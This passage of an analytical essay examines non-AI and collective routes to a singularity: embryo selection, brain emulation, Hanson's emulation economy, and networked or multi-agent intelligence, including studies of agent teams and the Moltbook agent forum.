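One large study also found a puzzling genetic pattern. Variants associated with higher test results in children who carried them tended to be associated with lower results in children whose parents carried them but did not pass them on (a correlation of −0.59). The researchers proposed that this came from a bias in who took part, but that did not fully account for it. The Infinitesimal suggests that some unknown source of error may be distorting the scores. Comparing siblings removes much of this risk, but the decisive test would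 be to follow children born after polygenic selection. The first was born in 2020, so nobody will know for many years how such children do as adults.

### Twenty-five years per generation

A participant in the reading group rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine". In this version, an ultraintelligent person could improve people, so an explosion of human intelligence should follow. The argument is as strong as Good's and has the same gap, because it assumes that the gains don't shrink. Another participant added that even a brilliant person doesn't have time to master every field.

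The bigger problem is speed. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051, and only then could she start to improve the method that produced her. Even if each generation were twice as productive at research as its parents, which is far more than a gain of six IQ points could produce, output would double only every 25 years, about as fast as the world economy already grows. Since childhood can't get much shorter, growth would be super-exponential only if each generation improved by a larger factor than the one before.

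Ordinary social change has raised IQ scores more than today's embryo selection could. Average scores rose across whole populations by about 3 points a decade, or 7.5 points per generation, for much of the twentieth century. Embryo selection requires IVF, which accounts for just over a million births a year, less than 1 percent of the world's total.

A small increase in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. A six-point gain would roughly triple the share of children who score above 145. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has imagined offering parents a similar benefit, a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". If a few exceptional people produce much of scientific progress, widespread selection could speed it up noticeably, but only after a generation.

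### Several generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom also described iterated embryo selection, which would avoid waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn those cells into sperm and eggs in six months or less. It would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process before implanting any. Ten rounds would take about five years instead of 250.

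Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, using a score as good as Herasight's, would gain 59 IQ points if siblings varied as much in the last round as in the first. Only about one person in 24,000 is that far above average today. Under Shulman and Bostrom's more optimistic assumption, the gain would be 115 points, which is beyond what IQ tests can measure. In their paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), they write that ordinary selection is unlikely to have drastic effects within 50 years, but that lab-grown reproductive cells could enable "very large changes".

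The missing technology is a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have done it in mice, and *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* describes plans to breed livestock this way. In 2023, *Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived In Vitro Gametogenesis and Synthetic Embryos* still reported major biological obstacles in humans. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* quotes a median forecast that the first baby from such cells will be born by 2033. That birth would demonstrate only one of the ten consecutive cycles that iterated embryo selection requires.

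Breeders would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. Gwern guesses that the first embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, though many families could share the expense. The scores are based on ordinary people, and nobody knows whether the effects of thousands of variants still add up in combinations that no living person has.

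Iterated selection would shorten every stage of biological enhancement except childhood. The first group of children could be far above the trend in human ability, which would be a true discontinuity, but the world would have about twenty years to observe them as they grew up.

### Copying a brain

An emulation would start with an adult's knowledge, so it would skip childhood. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a system that must produce the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain, whereas a simulation only has to produce the behaviour. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it doesn't.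 By this definition, the AI that Vinge expected to pass as a copy of a real person would be a simulation.

Building an emulation takes four kinds of work:

- **Recording.** While the animal is alive, researchers measure how its neurons behave.
- **Scanning.** After death they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
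- **Reconstruction.** Software lines up the images and traces every neuron and connection, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
- **Simulation.** A computer calculates how signals would pass through the connectome, ideally while connected to a real or virtual body.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
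| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About 50% of neurons |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of neurons |
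| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Small samples in patients |

The most successful work so far has been on the fly. Models built from its connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million connections. Current projects aim to map ten times the volume of that sample.

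The worm shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, and forty years later models reproduce only some of its behaviour. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly they affect one another. Most models also leave out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which of these details an emulation needs.

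They expect scanning to get easier sooner than recording, because researchers can take years to scan a preserved brain but must keep a living one alive while they record from it. Recording every neuron in a mammal may also run into physical limits. They therefore recommend studying worms, flies and zebrafish in full detail until researchers can infer from structure alone how neurons behave. Without that step, a perfect scan of a human brain would show its structure but not how its neurons behave.

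### Copies on the first day

As with AI, emulation would change the world most suddenly if the hardware were ready before the knowledge needed to use it, and today that looks likely. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, emulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes about 100 trillion operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. One top AI chip can perform that many operations, but the memory requires several chips. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. On the same assumptions, its emulation would fit in the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 chips, so a company with a million chips could run more than 100 copies of its first emulation straight away. More detailed model neurons could require far more hardware.

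Running the copies faster would be harder than making them, because the chips must constantly exchange signals, and the connections between them are already a bottleneck. Even a faster copy would be only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense.

Bostrom expected both emulation and biological enhancement to come through steady progress, and thought a jump was more likely on the path to AI. Researchers will see emulation coming, because a working mouse emulation should come before a human one. But an emulated mouse can't do office work, and a human emulation with small errors might be too confused to do it either. The economic value of emulation could therefore jump even if the technology improved smoothly.

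### Hanson's economy of emulations

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson explored what might happen if emulations arrived before other human-level AI and employers could copy them freely. In his scenario, most workers would be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, many of them running about a thousand times as fast as a human. Competition among copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware.

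In Hanson's main scenario, this economy doubles about every month, growing roughly 4,000-fold in a year, because factories can make workers as well as machines. That is slower than the doubling time of nine to sixteen days that Hanson estimates from historical growth modes, but still hundreds of times faster than today's growth.

The emulations might not find the change sudden. At a thousand times human speed, a month would feel like 83 years, so an economy that doubled every month would seem to them to double about once in a lifetime. Biological humans would see the whole era pass in perhaps a year or two.

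The factory delays that limit AI would also limit brain emulations, since emulated engineers would still have to wait for construction work such as setting concrete. Growth might stay far below Hanson's figure until robots had rebuilt most of industry.

### What AI does to both routes

AI is already speeding up emulation research. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, partly because software now does most of the tracing. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so AI systems that can do research could multiply the effort many times over. They would help most with tracing and modelling, and least with recording from living brains.

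Hengstschläger (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a door opener for a new era*, expects AI and advances in cell biology to reinforce each other in embryo selection. AI might find a way to grow eggs in the lab or make better use of genetic data, but it can't make a child grow up faster.

AI is therefore likely to reach superhuman intelligence first. Some forecasters expect it to take over AI research by 2028. Even if that happens twenty years later than they expect, children selected as embryos in 2026 will still be too young to have had much influence. Emulation doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, but it still needs a way to infer how neurons behave from their structure. If superhuman AI comes first, it might develop both technologies, which would then be results of the Singularity rather than its cause.

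The order could change if governments stopped AI development for a long time. A thirty-year ban would allow time for one generation of people produced by iterated selection, provided the laboratory methods worked early on. MIRI was unsure whether such people would make AI safer, since they might be wise enough to build it well but could also build it sooner.

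## An internet that wakes up

Vinge's remaining route relies on networks and their users, which already exist, rather than on a new kind of brain. In 1993 he suggested that together they might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The phrase mixes two claims. One is that a network could become conscious, so that it would feel like something to be the network. The other is that a network and its users could become good enough at solving problems to count as a superhuman mind, whether or not the whole is conscious.

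For the Singularity to happen this way, the network would have to be effective but would not have to be conscious. In Zorpette and Horgan's 2008 special report, Vinge's test for both the Internet scenario and Digital Gaia was whether the network had become effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Consciousness would not speed up progress if the network solved problems no better than its users. A network that outperformed every laboratory would speed up progress even without being conscious. Consciousness would therefore affect the speed of events only if a network needed it to perform that well, and nobody has shown that it does.

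### From Usenet to the global brain

Vinge's example of a network mind was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that began in 1980. A system administrator baffled by a fault could describe it there and often get an answer from a stranger who had already fixed it. Vinge thought the computer systems of 1993 would break under their own complexity without the edge this "group mind" gave the people running them. He compared the growing internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, except that the internet would run a million times faster and have people as its parts.

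Usenet mostly gave each member access to what other members already knew. Libraries and scientific journals had provided the same valuable service for centuries, only more slowly. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If outperforming one person is enough, the Internet scenario came true long before the internet existed. A more useful standard requires the network to outperform the societies that came before it by a wide and growing margin.

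In the Digital Gaia scenario, the devices would form the mind without people. In 2010 Vinge called this a "clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". To show how far it could go, he cited a novel by Karl Schroeder in which specks of dust evolve an aircraft on the spot when asked for one.

Connected devices are spreading faster than the software that could make them think as one. The market research firm IoT Analytics estimated that about 21 billion everyday devices were online in 2025, but most of them report to a company's servers and exchange nothing with the objects around them. They can still be made to act together suddenly. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai took over about 65,000 cameras, routers and similar devices in its first 20 hours, and about 600,000 at its peak, but it only used them to flood websites with traffic. Software that could run billions of devices as a single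 mind would have to be far more capable than Mirai, and would be hard to distinguish from an AI with unusually many sensors.

The most fully developed version that includes people is the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's "global brain". In 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed that links between web pages should strengthen with use, like connections between neurons. If many readers went from page A to page B, the links between the two pages would strengthen in both directions. If they went on to page C, a direct link from A to C would strengthen too. Bollen and Heylighen tried these rules on a network of 150 common English nouns with random links, and visitors' browsing gradually rearranged it until related words led to one another. Search engines and recommendation systems now learn from clicks in a broadly similar way.

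Heylighen's *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) later replied to Chalmers's argument about AI++. It argued that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world, so superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technology. This year's mathematical proofs count against the claim that such a network is necessary, because AI found them with very little contact with the physical world. Heylighen could answer that the AI was already part of the global brain because it had learned from human writing. But then almost any AI would be part of it, and the global brain would no longer be a separate route to a singularity.

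### Could the whole be conscious?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that large groups deserve more serious consideration than they get. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how their physical parts are organised.
2. Beings with very different parts could then be conscious too. Schwitzgebel imagines squid-like aliens whose brains are spread over detachable limbs that signal to one another with light, and mammoth-like aliens whose heads contain ant colonies in place of neurons. If such beings talked and acted as intelligently as people, it would be mere prejudice to deny that they were conscious.
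3. The United States also has a huge number of parts that exchange information in complicated ways. It responds to threats, keeps track of its own condition and makes statements about itself.
4. A materialist who thinks a rabbit is conscious therefore has no good reason to rule out the United States.

Schwitzgebel did not claim to have shown that the country is conscious. Readers who find the conclusion absurd can treat it as a reason to doubt materialism. The argument applies at least as well to the internet and its users, since the internet connects more people and carries more information than the country does.

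The third step is the easiest to attack. Explaining a government's statement doesn't require supposing a further mind, because some official wrote and understood it, whereas no single ant understands what the ant-headed alien says. But if each ant became clever enough to follow the conversation, the same objection would apply to the alien, and it is hard to see why the alien would then stop being conscious.

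According to integrated information theory, which Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi set out in Zorpette and Horgan's special report, consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ (phi), the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera sensor with a million light detectors can be in an enormous number of states, but its Φ is zero because each detector works alone. Φ is also low in systems of small, nearly independent modules. Most computers on the internet work separately and exchange messages now and then, so the internet's Φ should also be low.

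Tononi later added a rule called exclusion: when several systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. As long as a human brain is more integrated than the network connecting it to other brains, the person is conscious and the network isn't. If the connections ever became dense enough to reverse this, the network would become conscious and the people in it would stop being conscious. Under this theory, a small increase in connections could make a network wake up from one moment to the next. But its abilities need not change at that moment, and an outside observer might notice nothing.

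Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, gives a different result. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and compete for a small shared workspace, and that the winning information is broadcast to all the others. The internet is good at broadcasting, but it has no single workspace, since millions of messages circulate at once and most reach few people. A nation following one news event is a little closer to having one, and a team of AI agents that all read from and write to one database is closer still. However, some versions of the theory define the workspace in terms of particular neurons, which would exclude the AI agents.

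Neither theory is reliable enough to settle the matter. The Cogitate Consortium tested both in an experiment on 256 people, published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

### When groups beat their members

A crowd's combined guess is most accurate when its members guess independently. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of less than one percent.

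The benefit of a bigger crowd depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If each person's error has variance *σ*² and any two people's errors have correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* guesses has an error variance of

*σ*² · (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

With *ρ* = 0, ten people cut the typical error to 32 percent of one person's, and a million people cut it to 0.1 percent. With *ρ* = 0.2, ten people cut it to 53 percent and a million to 45 percent, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first few people.

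More communication can make a crowd's judgment worse. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's answers, their guesses moved closer together, but the group did not become more accurate. An internet that lets everyone see what everyone else thinks might do the same to a much larger crowd.

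Crowds are also good at finding the one person who knows the answer, as they did on Usenet, and at work that can be split into separate pieces, such as writing an encyclopedia. They do worse when every step depends on the one before. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an online chess game against Garry Kasparov, who won after 62 moves. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, largely because a small group around one of its official advisers, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised the analysis.

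Coordination takes more effort as a group grows. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people and 1,225 for fifty. The software engineer Frederick Brooks concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the new people need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Organisations avoid most of this communication by dividing people into departments, but then information is slow to reach the people who need it, or never reaches them.

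*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on group intelligence. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group tasks including puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for about 43 percent of the variation between groups, much as general intelligence does for individuals. In the first of their two studies, a group's score on this factor also predicted how well it later played draughts against a computer.

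The members' own intelligence was only weakly correlated with the group factor. The correlation was 0.15 for the members' average score and 0.19 for the highest individual score. Skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes had a slightly higher correlation, 0.26, but even that accounts for only about 7 percent of the differences between groups. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41).

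Other psychologists soon disputed the results. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data in 2017 and argued that a single factor explained little of how groups performed on many of the tasks. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups and that turn-taking had no effect. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues responded in 2021 with data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. Riedl's dataset is by far the largest, but several of his co-authors had originally proposed the factor.

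Whoever is right, the experiments provide little evidence about an internet mind. A factor of this kind shows that some groups are consistently better than others, which could be true even if every group did worse than its best member. None of Woolley's groups had more than five people, so they also avoided most of the problems that grow with size.

### Teams of AI agents

AI agents should find it easier than people to work in large groups. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can exchange messages at very high speed, and that one coordinating agent could deal with every member directly, without layers of management. Many agents may also be copies of the same model, which makes them less likely to work against each other. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and the formula for averaging shows how much this reduces the advantage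 of a large group.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave every arrangement the same tools and the same total budget for thinking. Some teams had a coordinator, some let the agents debate, and some did both. In the rest, the agents worked alone and the system simply joined their results.

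| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | About 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | About 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | About 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They did best in financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. Making an object in *Minecraft* takes a few steps in a fixed order, but teams still split these steps among several agents and spent much of their budget on messages. Using a team also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 percent of the time, because there was less to gain.

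Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the text the agents produced. The difference in results was much smaller, with teams failing 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about a global network. The teams had at most four agents, and they shared a fixed budget, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing up a given amount of thinking. A growing network would also increase the total amount of thinking.

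Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, did let the budget grow. They gave eight web programming jobs to teams of 1 to 32 agents and counted the tokens used. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose. Wu, Liang and Hu treat eight as the most efficient size, but total token use kept rising as teams grew, and an extra agent that did almost nothing would also lower the average. The rise beyond eight is more informative, because it suggests that each agent was using more and more tokens to keep up with the others.

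Much larger teams have succeeded where people designed them for the job. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. Dozens of agents had written the first such proof two months earlier. OpenAI's AI used 10,000 agents to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

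Mathematics suits large teams unusually well. A long proof breaks into many smaller statements, a program such as Lean can check each one, and an agent can use a checked statement without asking anyone to confirm it. We can't tell from either project how much of the success came from the number of agents, because nobody published a run of the same model with a tenth as many.

### General intelligence from limited agents

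Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose that AI as general as a person might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent receives the request and uses a second to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them. It then combines the results.

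Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favour groups of specialist agents, because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs and cheaper specialists are good enough. Standard communication protocols would let the specialists find and hire one another. People might also take part. If the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow tasks or physical work, the whole group would still, in their view, be a patchwork in a weaker sense.

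The transition could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks and assigning them to agents. Such a program would not change the agents themselves, so tests of individual models would not detect the transition. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

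Kim's results partly support the proposal, because teams did help most with financial analysis. But single agents already managed about a third of those tasks, and the members of Tomašev's imaginary team differ mainly in their tools, which a developer could give to one agent. The proposal looked stronger in 2025, when no single model seemed close to general. As the best models become more general, a patchwork of weaker ones has less to add. A group of the best models could still do more than any one of them, and that would matter more for a Singularity.

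### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, was an accidental test of whether a superhuman mind emerges when enough agents can talk to one another. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and some seemed to found a religion, debate their own consciousness and plan a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

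People were behind most of the spectacle. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests a person giving orders. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 percent posted at regular intervals and 54.8 percent were clearly irregular. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is only indirect evidence, and it did not match other signs of human involvement such as promotional language. But security researchers also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million agents.

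By April the site had more than two million agents. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions there. Discussions reached the right answer to three of them, or 0.14 percent. GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0 percent correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent. The discussions scored so low mainly because 98.4 percent of the questions got no reply. Even on the 35 that got replies, the discussions were right less often than either model.

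Two easier tests had similar results. The researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among several comments. The agents could combine information but had no reason to. They ignored 93 of the problems, though 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. Of the posts that only asked agents to continue a sequence of numbers, 70 percent got no response.

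Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents also hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they talked to. No lasting leaders emerged, and the community had no shared memory of past events. Yet *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook reproduced many statistical regularities of human online communities. A population of agents can evidently resemble a human community statistically and still solve problems worse than one of its members.

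Moltbook is evidence against the idea that connecting many agents is enough, but it is a poor test of what agents could do together if someone gave them a common goal.

### Sudden connection, gradual intelligence

One property of networks does appear suddenly. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out what happens as links join random pairs of nodes. While nodes have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of small separate clusters. Once the average passes 1, a single giant cluster forms. A node stays outside it only if none of the node's links leads into it, so the giant cluster's share *S* of all nodes satisfies

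*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

where *c* is the average number of links per node.

| Average links per node | Links in a network of a million nodes | Share of nodes in the giant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450,000 | None |
| 1.1 | 550,000 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 750,000 | 58% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | 94% |

Between the first two rows, the number of links rises by 22 percent, while the largest cluster grows from about 1,000 nodes to about 176,000. An extrapolation from the cluster's earlier size would have been far too low, even though the number of links increased smoothly.

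Human networks passed this threshold long ago, and no superhuman mind followed. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander et al., 2011) found that Facebook's 721 million active users had about 190 friends each on average, and that 99.9 percent of them belonged to one cluster. But an idea can travel along a path between two people only if somebody at each step notices it, understands it and passes it on.

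A more relevant quantity is *b*, the number of further useful contributions that each contribution prompts. If *b* is below 1, one starting idea leads to 1/(1 − *b*) contributions in total, counting itself. That is 10 if *b* is 0.9 and 100 if *b* is 0.99. If *b* is above 1, the chain continues until ideas or attention run out. This is Yudkowsky's chain reaction with contributions in place of improvements in intelligence.

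This is the strongest argument for a sudden awakening. A new way of organising agents that raised *b* from 0.9 to 0.99 would make them only 10 percent better at getting useful replies, but each starting idea would lead to ten times as much work. Tomašev's improved program for dividing up tasks might have such an effect. Moltbook was far from the point where this could happen. Li and colleagues' 2,158 exam questions attracted about ten comments with any substantive reasoning, which makes *b* roughly 0.005. Even a tenfold improvement in so low a value would hardly change the total.

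Long chains of replies don't amount to intelligence either, since rumours and financial panics spread the same way. The network also needs a way to reject bad contributions before others build on them, a memory that keeps the good ones, and a way to send each problem to a member who can work on it. The teams that proved theorems had exact checking and, in Martin's case, a shared database. Most of science has no checker like Lean, so a network would have to wait for experiments to test its ideas. A sudden gain is therefore most likely in mathematics and programming.

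After such a gain, the network would perform at a higher level but would not necessarily keep accelerating. To keep accelerating, its work would have to improve its members or the connections between them. Human members improve only as fast as people learn. AI agents could do research that produces better agents, but further growth would then depend on the returns to that research and the supply of chips, just as it does inside a single AI company.
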